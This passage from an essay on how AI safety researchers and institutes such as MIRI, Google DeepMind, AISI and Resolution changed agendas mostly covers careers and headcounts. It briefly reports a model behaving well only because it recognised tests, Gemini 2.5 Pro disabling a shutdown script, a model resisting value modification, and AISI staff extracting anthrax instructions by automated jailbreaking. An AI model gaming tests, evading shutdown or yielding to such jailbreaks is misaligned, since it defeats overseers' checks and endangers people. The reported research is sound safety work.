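Lisa Thiergart, then MIRI's research manager, disagreed with the new strategy in a footnote to the post that announced it. She accepted that a push on policy and communications could help in the short term, but saw research as the institute's greater advantage in the longer term. She thought it should hire more empirical researchers, whose work should support regulation. For example, she argued, governments needed to know how to regulate AI using metrics, and nobody had worked out how to do that properly.

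She also thought that MIRI could draw on its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for this work. To take a hypothetical example, a standard might require a developer to show that an AI system will not disable its monitoring, even after an update. A theorist who has studied self-modification could list the assumptions this guarantee depends on, and an inspector could then check whether those assumptions hold for a real system.

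Thiergart got part of what she wanted. She founded MIRI's technical governance team in February 2024. That year the team commented on draft AI risk management documents from NIST, the US standards agency, and on a framework by four senators. In 2025 it published a research agenda and worked with Soares and Yudkowsky on a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. It also took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* lists identifying when current safety plans are likely to fail as one of the team's aims, which is close to her idea of technical work that supports regulators.

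This work shows much less sign of agent foundations. The team has mainly asked whether anyone could monitor the computing power behind frontier AI and what an international halt would look like, which are questions that call for knowledge of chips, verification and diplomacy. Soares and Yudkowsky brought long experience of theory to the treaty, but writing a treaty takes many other skills, and nothing indicates that it depended on their theorems.

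The team's staff came from elsewhere as well. MIRI describes the backgrounds of four current and former members:

| Researcher | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Lisa Thiergart | Machine learning, then experiments on steering a model through its internal activations |
| Peter Barnett | Physics, then research on how AI systems learn what to value |
| Aaron Scher | Psychology, then managing projects on sycophancy and interpretability |
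| David Abecassis | Video game design, then research on competition between the US and China |

Three of the four had worked on technical alignment, so skills did transfer from one agenda to another. Barnett is the clearest example of a researcher whom MIRI redeployed. He joined in December 2022 to work on alignment and later moved to governance within the institute. But these researchers were early in their careers and had fairly general technical skills, and none had spent years on the foundations of agency. Lazear's model would predict this pattern, though four people who chose to move are a weak test of it.

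The job itself may also favour people who already know more than a mathematician about hardware or policy. In its job advertisement *Technical Governance Researcher*, MIRI asks for concise and compelling writing and an ability to present the team's research. A mathematician might have both skills, but so might plenty of these other applicants.

Thiergart's career suggests that she was right about standards. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports in its profile *Lisa Thiergart* that she later founded a project on SL5, a security level meant to protect AI data centres against attacks by nation states. Her team wrote the first SL5 standard. The work brought together more than 100 specialists in security engineering, which is again a different expertise from agent foundations.

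None of this refutes her claim about theory, because MIRI never really tested it. The institute considered reorienting the theorists but let them go four months after the governance team began. To test the claim fairly, MIRI might have put one theorist on the governance team for a year and checked whether the team's standards improved. This would have cost about one salary, which MIRI advertised at $120,000 to $200,000 for governance jobs. It would also have required a willing theorist, and Demski, for one, preferred to continue his research.

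### What the institute kept

The leaders were the most stable part of MIRI. All five listed on its page in May 2026 had joined by 2015. Malo Bourgon became chief executive in 2023. He had joined in 2012 with a master's degree in engineering and worked as an analyst before running operations, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Malo Bourgon*. He has since testified about AI to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. His career fits Karnofsky's advice about aptitudes rather well, since running an organisation is useful whatever its agenda.

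Researchers were much less likely to stay. None of the engineering programme recruits named above was on the 2026 page. The page listed 21 staff below the leadership. About ten worked in communications or outreach, four worked in technical governance, and another four, including Eisenstat and Fallenstein, had general research titles. In early 2020 the research team alone had been about as large as this whole group of 21.

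MIRI could redirect its money more easily than its staff. Donors gave so much in 2020 and 2021, when MIRI was still mainly a research institute, that it didn't need a fundraiser for six years. At the end of 2024 it had about $16 million in reserve, enough for two years of the new work. The reserves let its leaders change direction before they knew whether anyone would fund that work. They said they were unsure whether their old funders would, partly because so much had changed since those funders last decided.

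At least one funder kept supporting MIRI after it moved from theory to policy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave MIRI more than $900,000 in 2020, and in 2025 it offered $1.6 million to match other donations. It gave relatively little to AFFINE, a loose group of theorists who had worked at MIRI. The fund may have come to prefer policy to theory, or it may have seen an established institute with a record and an office as a safer choice. If the second explanation is right, MIRI kept some of the reputation that the theorists had helped to build.

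That reputation helped in the new work, because Soares and Yudkowsky could say they had spent years on the problem. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a bestseller in 2025, and several members of Congress told MIRI that it had affected their thinking. But their reputation also brought old disputes with it. One reviewer objected that Yudkowsky had formed his views before deep learning dominated the field and had reached the same conclusions about a completely different technology.

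A MIRI employee replied that the argument was always that a system powerful enough to do what people want is very hard to make safe, however it is built. Whether or not the argument is correct, its generality explains why the institute could keep it through every change since 2003. General reasoning about why AI is dangerous was as useful for a book as for a research agenda, unlike the theorems and the Haskell code.

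Staff lists and budgets are firm evidence of who stayed and what the institute could afford. The stated reasons for changing direction are harder to check, because the same few leaders made the decisions, explained them and judged the results. Their admission that the engineering programme had failed is more credible than most such statements, since it could have cost them donations. But they can't know what would have happened if they had kept the theorists or handed over to new leaders.

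MIRI is also an unusual institution. Its founder still has great influence, its donors have given it a lot of freedom, and it had enough savings to keep operating while it decided what to do next. A university department or a group with a two-year grant would have struggled to do the same. Organisations that fail to change direction often close without publishing an account of it. MIRI's case therefore shows that an institute can survive a change of agenda even if most of its researchers don't stay, but not how often this happens.

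That distinction matters to a funder who wants to be ready for several possible risks. Someone who gave to MIRI in 2020 to build up research capacity ended up helping to pay for a public campaign. They may well be pleased with that, but if they wanted the theoretical work to continue, they would have had to fund the theorists separately, because the reserves stayed with the institute.

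## Technical teams and researchers who changed agenda

MIRI changed direction mainly by replacing its researchers. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to explain what neural networks compute, kept at least some of the same people when it changed direction in 2025. Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Lewis Smith had worked on the method the team cut back. Arb Research credits each of them with other work that year, on detecting deception or on models that resist shutdown. This should have been one of the easier moves in the field, because they stayed with the same employer and kept most of their tools.

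### New goals for the same tools

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, which researchers hope will match concepts people recognise. The team judged its autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced that activity while using few features, but nobody knew how accurate a useful autoencoder had to be.

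Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tried autoencoders on a practical task, detecting prompts in which the user intends harm. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some test prompts hid a harmful request behind a jailbreak that was absent from the training data. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected a classifier that used only a few autoencoder features to work well on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

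The competing method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. It was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features it fitted them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded relevant information.

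These results came from one task, and the team said it would not have changed direction on them alone. But other tests were also discouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders at several jobs, including spotting accidental patterns in data. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote the paper, so this evidence was not fully independent. A later test by a separate group supports the decision more strongly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

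By the end of 2025 the team had stopped aiming for a nearly complete account of how a network works. Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability he had hoped for was probably dead. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the new programme. Researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then a measurable task on current models that stands in for it. To practise finding hidden goals, for example, one group can train a goal into a model and another can try to discover it. Researchers try the simplest methods first. When exploring without a fixed task, they aim to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising.

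The team thinks several of its skills transferred well, including manipulating a model's internal activity, finding deeper explanations for odd behaviour, and testing hypotheses when nobody knows the right answer. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team measured how the model's internal activity differed between two contrasting prompts and subtracted that difference while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. The researchers needed to know how to work with a model's internals, but they did not need autoencoders, which did no better than the single pair of prompts.

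Google DeepMind's investigation of shutdown is weaker evidence for transfer. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro model sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team solved this by testing explanations, a habit it admits is "hardly unique to interpretability", and never looked inside the model. A careful new hire might have done as well, so the Anthropic case is better support for preferring an experienced interpretability researcher to a newcomer.

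The team also had to learn to measure its progress on practical tasks, and it now thinks its work in 2024 could have gone much faster if it had done so from the start. Not everyone needs to work this way, as Lindsey's team shows. One of its projects, on what makes a chatbot behave like an assistant, went on for a month or two without a clear goal before finding anything. Google DeepMind attributes that team's success partly to excellent research taste and early access to new models, and doesn't expect many other researchers to have either.

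A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have said in advance how the most important breakthroughs would be useful. Newton, for example, could hardly have planned the uses of mechanics before inventing it. The Google DeepMind team allows some research driven by curiosity, but within time limits too short to develop a theory of mechanics. Changing agenda left the team's work on autoencoders unfinished and, if the objection is right, also made the team less likely to find something that takes ten years to prove useful. Google DeepMind replied that long projects usually break down into shorter steps that researchers can check.

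The team believes its new approach has already proved more promising, but these are the same people who chose it. Models also became more interesting to study over the same period, so the old approach might also have produced more if the team had kept using it.

### From theory to experiments

A theorist who moves to experiments has to change tools too. Arb Research's catalogue now lists Alex Turner, who used to do mathematics at a whiteboard, among Google DeepMind's safety staff. He is an author of work on steering Gemini. The catalogue also connects him with inoculation prompting, in which trainers ask a model for mild misbehaviour so that it is less likely to learn misbehaviour in general.

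Evan Hubinger made a similar move. He was the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a theoretical paper on how a trained model might acquire its own goals and then behave well during training so that nobody changes them. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen counts the paper as part of the MIRI-adjacent tradition. Hubinger now leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team.

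In his case, it is fairly easy to see how theory could help. The Anthropic experiment in which a model tried to keep its trained values from being modified tests nearly the same idea. Somebody who had spent years thinking about that danger would know what to look for and which harmless explanations to rule out. But an engineer could learn the idea from the paper in an afternoon, so the theorist's lasting advantage would have to be in thinking of the next hypothesis. Both men moved from work in which a proof settles the question to work in which a different prompt or model might overturn the evidence.

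Their jobs show that they stayed in the field, but not whether either man is more productive than he was as a theorist, or better than an engineer who started at the same time. Even with a detailed memoir, it would be hard to separate what they learned by doing theory from the ability that let them do it. The safety teams at AI companies also grew quickly, so people who joined early had a good chance of becoming senior whatever they had done before.

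### Specialists from outside

Some organisations recruit specialists from established fields to work on safety problems that suit what they already know. Timaeus, for example, is a nonprofit where mathematicians and physicists study how neural networks learn. In *Announcing Timaeus*, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) said the nonprofit would start with singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study learning. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe had developed the theory well before anyone applied it to AI safety.

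The theory starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's parameters can give almost the same error. If *V*(ε) is the volume of settings whose error is within ε of the best, then, ignoring a possible logarithmic factor,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ,

where *c* is a constant and λ is called the learning coefficient. Suppose there is one parameter, *w*, and ε is 0.0001. If the error is *w*², the good settings form a strip 0.02 wide, and λ is 1/2. If the error is *w*⁴, the strip is 0.2 wide, ten times wider, and λ is 1/4. A small λ means that good settings are plentiful.

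This affects which solution a network is likely to learn. For a learner that follows the rules of probability exactly, the favoured solution after *n* examples is roughly the one with the lowest

*nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is its average error. Take a simple solution with an error of 0.11 and a λ of 2, and a complicated one with an error of 0.10 and a λ of 10. The learner favours the simple solution until it has seen about 7,100 examples, then switches to the complicated one. A change like this could matter for safety if the two solutions behave alike in tests but differently afterwards. Real networks only approximate such a learner, so researchers have to check by experiment whether the theory describes them.

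Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured position in pure mathematics to work on this at Timaeus. His algebraic geometry carried over almost unchanged, because finding λ for a complicated network is a problem in that subject. He and his colleagues had to add experimental work on networks. Resolution, a nonprofit that Murfet helped found in 2026, says the research has reached practical applications on models with billions of parameters.

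He also compares well with newcomers, at least on paper. A machine learning engineer would need years to learn the geometry, so an employer who wants both skills might find it quicker to teach a geometer to run experiments. This advantage matters only if singular learning theory proves useful for safety. Resolution's founders say the theory might show researchers when to intervene in a model's training, but not what behaviour to aim for.

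The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has tried to recruit specialists on a larger scale. Its Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says AISI deliberately chose areas it thought the safety community underrated.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, was one of those areas. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that many plans for safe training rely on people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, and that the theory can help determine when such supervision should work. One such plan is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides between them.

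Suppose the two systems disagree about the sum of a million numbers, too many for the judge to add up. Each system states a total for each half of the list. Since their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half they disagree about and asks them to divide it again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. A complexity theorist can prove results about procedures like this without training a network. But the proof assumes that the systems argue as well as they can, and researchers still have to find out whether training produces that behaviour.

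Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, helped to recruit for the project. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025), he invited Lean users, including people who had never worked on safety. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and Irving said its users could apply their skills to making software more secure and checking the mathematics behind safety results.

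Experts from mature fields often find alignment frustrating because its central concepts are vague and it is hard to see how a result would help. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Lau and Irving recommend writing problems in the language of each discipline and stating what the formal version leaves out. Specialists then have less to learn, because someone who already understands alignment does the translating. However, this approach relies heavily on the translator's judgment, since a complexity theorist who solves a badly chosen problem may not be able to tell that the answer is useless.

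The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. By then its budget had grown to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million per project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the funded projects were in only eight countries.

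The winners included the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are trying to make training more predictable. LawZero, a nonprofit that already worked on safe AI, also won. AISI's announcement gives the number of institutions and countries applicants came from, which shows wide interest. It doesn't include how many applicants were new to alignment, so it doesn't show how many people the project brought into the field.

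Whether the newcomers stay will depend partly on what happens when their funding ends, since Myers found that it takes a lot of money to move biomedical scientists away from their usual topics. The government expected to open a second round in summer 2026, but AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, so a mathematician newly interested in alignment would have had to find another funder or wait. These academics still have their old jobs and subjects, so they can easily try alignment and then leave it.

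### Back towards theory

Irving's own career shows that people can misjudge what they are giving up. He had worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, and left DeepMind in December 2023 to join AISI. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls thinking that he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the research he cared about seemed to need a company's models and computing power. He now calls this "a bad take". Some research does need that access, but he thinks working at a company led him to overlook useful work that doesn't.

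His technical knowledge was useful in government within his first few days, when officials asked him to check the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on one narrow subject, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end he spent about 80% of it across most of AISI's research teams. He gave up close access to a company's strongest models but could keep working on alignment.

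Irving left AISI for family reasons and launched a nonprofit called Sequent in June 2026 with members of the Institute's alignment team and of Timaeus. He renamed it two weeks later after discovering a start-up with the same name. Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the new name refers both to a method of generating proofs in logic and to a technique in algebraic geometry for making singular shapes easier to analyse. Researchers use that technique to work out λ.

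Resolution's founders think experiments at AI companies are unlikely to give enough confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that it will be safe. They want to combine theory with experiments and automate much of both. Each research director will have considerable freedom to hire and choose projects within one area. The areas will share engineers, security and fundraising, but each will keep some of the independence of a small group.

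The nonprofit wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Besides theorists, it is recruiting experimental researchers and engineers who want more rigour, along with operations and security staff. It has also advertised for a research scientist in a philosophy programme, in Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*. One of its founders, Alex Holness-Tofts, had previously done organisational work in the field. According to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, he built a headhunting service for AI safety jobs and then ran strategy and operations for the Alignment Project. His career further supports Karnofsky's view that organisational skills transfer well.

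Resolution doesn't plan to recruit people who need a lot of mentoring. It says that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how much money the field can spend well, and admits that its choice may reduce opportunities for beginners. An organisation that expects superintelligence within a few years has good reason to prefer researchers who change agenda to newcomers who would take two years to train. But hiring this way means competing with other employers for a small group of researchers and doing little to enlarge that group.

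Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant took only six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Of the total, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The full grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million for 60 teams. This comparison uses the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution to the project, which OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts at $7.5 million and AISI puts at £5.6 million.

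The grant also shows that demand for an old skill can return suddenly. Gillen reports that Resolution has formed an agent foundations team with himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Demski and Garrabrant had lost their jobs at MIRI when it let its theory team go in 2024. The new team will continue MIRI's style of research, including Demski's work on trust, and hopes to take on interns and junior researchers later.

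These theorists hardly had to retrain, because Demski, at least, had never stopped doing theory. The new skill they need is using AI to speed up their research, and Gillen isn't sure how much AI will help. He also thinks the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that slowing the race towards it is generally a higher priority. MIRI's leaders held similar views when they gave up on theory. So two groups can broadly agree about the risk and still choose different work, because each also considers what its people are good at.

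This supports funding a small group to stay in an unfashionable agenda. In 2026, Resolution could recruit several people with years of experience in agent foundations. If they had all left for software companies in 2024, even $160 million could not have quickly replaced that experience. But they got through the gap on whatever grants and jobs they could find, and if funders rely on that again, fewer of them may be left next time.

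### Moving many people at once

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, roughly two to four times as many people as Resolution hopes to employ after two years. A company can reassign its staff without each of them having to find a grant or a new employer. The engineers could also keep using general skills such as programming, testing and debugging large systems.

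The engineers mostly changed what they built or protected. Few of them would have had to decide which research questions were worth asking, which theorists and interpretability researchers seem to find the hardest part of a move. A company could probably move engineers into running alignment experiments almost as fast, but it would still need people to choose the experiments. The size of the transfer also doesn't show how well the engineers did in security, where a specialist might notice weaknesses that a good product engineer would miss.

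### Who gets to tell the story

Nearly everyone named here still works on AI safety, usually in a senior job. People who tried a new agenda and then left for a bank or a software company have little reason to write about it and are unlikely to be invited to speak about it. A collection of successful careers will therefore make skills look more transferable than they are.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error could be. Suppose 20 researchers leave an agenda. Eight keep 80% of their productivity and twelve keep 30%, so the average transfer is 0.5. If six of the eight publish accounts but only one of the twelve does, the average among the published accounts is 0.73. In the earlier example, the funder's threshold was 0.75 with a year of retraining and a 40% chance of a shift. The published average is very close to that threshold, but the true average is far below it.

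There are published accounts of failure. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* is an organiser's account of an attempt to get people working on the hardest part of alignment for up to five weeks. The program attracted 298 applicants, about half of them with doctorates, but failed, largely because of mistakes that the organiser considers fixable. This account, too, comes from someone who still had plans for doing it better. It is evidence that many qualified people are willing to try alignment, but it provides much less evidence about what happens to them afterwards.

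A fair sample would have to start from a point before anyone knew who would succeed. Researchers could list everyone working on an agenda on a certain date, including junior staff and people on short grants, and trace them all five years later. They would need to ask those who left the field why they did, since someone who left for a better salary might have been able to do the new work. They would also need experts to judge samples of each person's work from before and after the move, without knowing who wrote them. To test whether experience helped, they would have to compare these people with newcomers who started the new work at the same time.

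Somebody could do part of this with the Alignment Project, which shortlisted 101 proposals and rejected 41 of them. They could follow the leaders of the funded and rejected projects and see how many still work on alignment in 2031. The comparison would be fairest among proposals close to the cut-off, as the funded ones were presumably better on average. Even with all 101 proposals, it would reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more. The project would also need to record now which applicants were new to alignment, because those who lose interest will be much harder to reach in five years.

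## Headcounts and the growth of governance work after 2022

Nobody has followed a generation of AI safety researchers from one agenda to the next, but workforce estimates for 2022 and 2025 show roughly where the new jobs appeared. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that technical work doubled from about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) to about 600, while non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy grew fivefold, from about 100 to about 500.

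### How the counts work

McAleese made a list of organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed how many people at each worked on safety. Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one full-time equivalent (FTE). He also assigned each technical organisation to a single category. Adding up his 2025 list gives these totals.

| Technical category | FTEs |
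|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly experimental | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Everything else | 52 |

Agent foundations has only 8 of the 604 technical FTEs, at three small organisations. McAleese treats MIRI's technical work as having ended in 2024, so he leaves out the two people with theory backgrounds who stayed there. He also leaves out Garrabrant and Demski, who were independent by 2025, because his list includes hardly anyone outside an organisation. In 2022 he had counted about 80 such people, including independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. Some skills are also not visible from the categories. Timaeus is listed under interpretability, for example, although many of its researchers are mathematicians.

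Several readers thought the totals were too low. The totals leave out academics who work on safety without describing it that way, and one reader thought Chinese research groups were notably missing. Others were surprised that McAleese listed only 30 technical FTEs at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. He replied that he had tried to count teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, and that these companies might have many more staff who worked on it some of the time.

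The closest thing to an update for 2026 covers only AI companies. Olson (2026) roughly estimated their safety staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her total as about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. McAleese had counted 105 FTEs at the first three, including governance staff. The companies may have hired quickly in between, but differences in who counts as a safety researcher probably explain more of a gap this large.

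McAleese also changed how he estimated past years. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from almost nothing to its current size. In 2025 he assumed that each had always been its current size, so he gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010. The new method more than doubled his estimate for 2016. One reader who had been in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on extinction risk from AI that year, compared with about 50 in the new estimate. The change makes his growth curves unreliable, but it doesn't affect the two headline totals, since he counted each at the time.

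### What the totals imply about converts

Non-technical work gained about 400 FTEs between the two counts. If all 300 of the technical researchers in 2022 had moved into it, they would have filled three-quarters of the new posts, leaving a quarter for people from elsewhere. Technical employers would then have needed 600 new people to reach their 2025 total, which is hard to believe, so former technical researchers almost certainly filled a much smaller share of the posts.

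The minimum of a quarter is less reliable, though, because some of the growth came from a more complete list. Only 195 of the non-technical FTEs in 2025 were at organisations that started this work in 2023 or later. Another 107 were at ten organisations that existed before 2022 but were missing from the earlier list, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. McAleese also raised his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 4 to 25. One of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of those 25 worked on risks from very advanced AI, which would reduce the centre's increase to about two people.

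If the older organisations had not grown, non-technical work would have gained only about 200 FTEs. The technical researchers of 2022 could then have filled every new post, so the headcounts would not limit the share filled by people who had moved from technical work. Growth was probably between 200 and 400 FTEs, since many of the older organisations did hire.

Even perfectly accurate totals couldn't show how many people moved over from technical work, because the change in a workforce is the number of people who joined, from any field, minus the number who left. Very different patterns of joining and leaving can produce the same total, as in this invented example.

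| Non-technical workforce | Few converts | Many converts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in 2022 | 100 | 100 |
| Joined from technical safety work | 10 | 150 |
| Joined from elsewhere | 410 | 330 |
| Left | 20 | 80 |
| Staff in 2025 | 500 | 500 |

Converts make up about 2% of the people who joined in one column and 31% in the other. Telling which figure is closer to the truth would require tracing individual careers from 2022 to 2025, including those of people who left the field. Public career histories would be enough for a first attempt, though they wouldn't show how converts compared with newcomers.

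Such a study would also need to classify jobs differently. All 100 FTEs in the evaluations category are at three organisations that started in 2023, including AISI. McAleese counts 50 of AISI's staff as technical and 25 as governance. A researcher who left an AI company to test models for AISI would therefore still count as technical, and the headcounts would not show their move towards governance. Counting evaluations as technical AI governance would raise the growth in governance work from 400 to 500 FTEs.

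### Who filled the government posts

Three government bodies, the European AI Office, AISI and the American institute, account for 85 of the 195 non-technical FTEs at new organisations. They are good places to look for researchers who moved from technical work to governance, because governments wanted technical knowledge that few civil servants had.

AISI's early recruitment was mostly for technical jobs. In January 2024 AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, advertised ten kinds of job, none of them for a policy analyst. Three were to lead teams working on hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and the safeguards that developers put on their models. The others included research scientist, head of engineering, software engineer, frontend developer and chief information security officer. Many of these jobs suited a good engineer from outside the field at least as well as a safety researcher.

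The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff, who came from companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories. Its policy, operations and strategy staff came from the prime minister's office, national security and business. AISI seems to have hired existing technical and policy specialists more than it retrained people from one field to work in the other. Some senior staff did move between fields. Geoffrey Irving advised on policy after leaving DeepMind, and Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer.

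The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the work of some of AISI's technical staff. Four of them tried to get anthrax instructions from a chatbot. It refused direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. In another test, AISI had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Building that test required people who understood how hackers work, so AISI needed more than experience in alignment research.

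In a more recent job advertisement, the AI Security Institute lists experience that strong candidates "may also have", including alignment or control research, adversarial testing of any kind of system, and writing production-quality code. Alignment researchers moving into this work have an advantage, but so do people who have tested the security of other systems, such as banking software.

Research skills matter more where the risk is less familiar. Irving explains in *Reflections on AISI* that when developers agree on a danger and already have defences against it, as they do for AI help with making biological weapons, AISI can concentrate on breaking those defences. When AISI began work on control, no developer had any defences to attack, so its researchers had to invent some and then split into teams to defend and attack them. This work requires turning a disputed danger into an experiment,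 which empirical alignment researchers already do in their regular work.

Technical staff have also helped to write standards. Irving checked the wording of the Seoul Commitments, and in April 2026 the UK planned to publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Testers know which requirements a developer could meet without making a model safer, so drafting standards is a natural extension of their work. MIRI's technical governance team is a smaller example of the same move from technical alignment to policy.

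The government has trouble keeping AISI's staff. Those below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some described the job to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expected to leave. Becker described the same problem in the military in his account of general training. AISI's testers learn skills that much richer employers also want.

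### Fellowships as another source of staff

Governance organisations have also trained many people. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, trained a record 74 people in its full-time, three-month fellowship in 2025. If non-technical work gained 400 FTEs over three years, or about 130 a year, this one programme trained more than half as many people as the field added annually. Its alumni went on to work at the US Senate, AISI and Google DeepMind, among other places.

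However, fellows are not necessarily beginners. A physicist or alignment researcher might use three months at GovAI to change direction, and a count of fellows would not distinguish them from recent politics graduates. Fellowships could therefore be bringing newcomers into governance in place of people from technical fields, or helping people from those fields make the switch. GovAI could settle this for its own programme by publishing how many fellows had previously worked on technical safety and where they were two years later.

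Three months may also be too short to learn how a legislature or ministry works. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, MATS Research recommended, among other things, placing trainees directly in policy settings. In 2025, GovAI ran separate groups in Washington and London and restarted a course on American AI policy. Both of GovAI's choices make sense if knowing a particular government is an important part of the job.

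### When the American institute changed its mission

Expertise in a particular government is useful only while that government wants it. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) describes CAISI's current focus as the "demonstrable risks" of advanced AI, including AI help with chemical and biological weapons and tampering with the data used to train American systems.

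Model testing continued after the change. Early in the new administration, CAISI began working with OpenAI and Anthropic to check models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Someone who could measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack could do much the same work under the center's old name or its new one.

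The purpose of the measurements changed somewhat. In its job notice for a *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, CAISI seeks someone to evaluate American and foreign systems, follow international competition in AI and track how widely people use it. These duties require many of the same skills as safety testing, plus some knowledge of economics and the Chinese industry. The formal requirements are much more general. Applicants need experience related to information technology that shows attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. CAISI recruits under a rule for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", so former safety researchers who can run evaluations should find openings there.

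A focus on demonstrable risks disadvantages researchers who study dangers that have not yet appeared. Irving describes risks ranging from those already present, such as misuse, to those whose plausibility experts still dispute, such as AI systems escaping control. An official who wants demonstrable risks can more easily defend a budget for the first kind. Even a good theorist would find it very hard to justify work on how a future system might trust its successor on those grounds.

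CAISI's leadership was less stable than its testing programme. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* describes a Washington Post report that Collin Burns lost the directorship in spring 2026 after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason.

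Experience at a leading AI company is ordinarily among the most valuable things a technical expert can bring to government, and at AISI it helped people get senior jobs. In Washington, Burns lost his job because of it during a dispute between the administration and Anthropic. He presumably knew as much about AI as before, but he had lost the trust of the people he advised. Political trust of this kind is agenda-specific capacity, and someone can lose it without changing agenda.

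These events are better evidence about directors than about ordinary staff. Outsiders would need staff records to tell whether CAISI kept most of its evaluators through the change or replaced nearly all of them, because its testing would look similar either way.

Britain renamed its institute in 2025 as well, replacing "Safety" with "Security". The minister responsible, Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. But a new name is weak evidence that a research agenda has ended, since AISI still does research on alignment and control and launched the Alignment Project five months after it was renamed.

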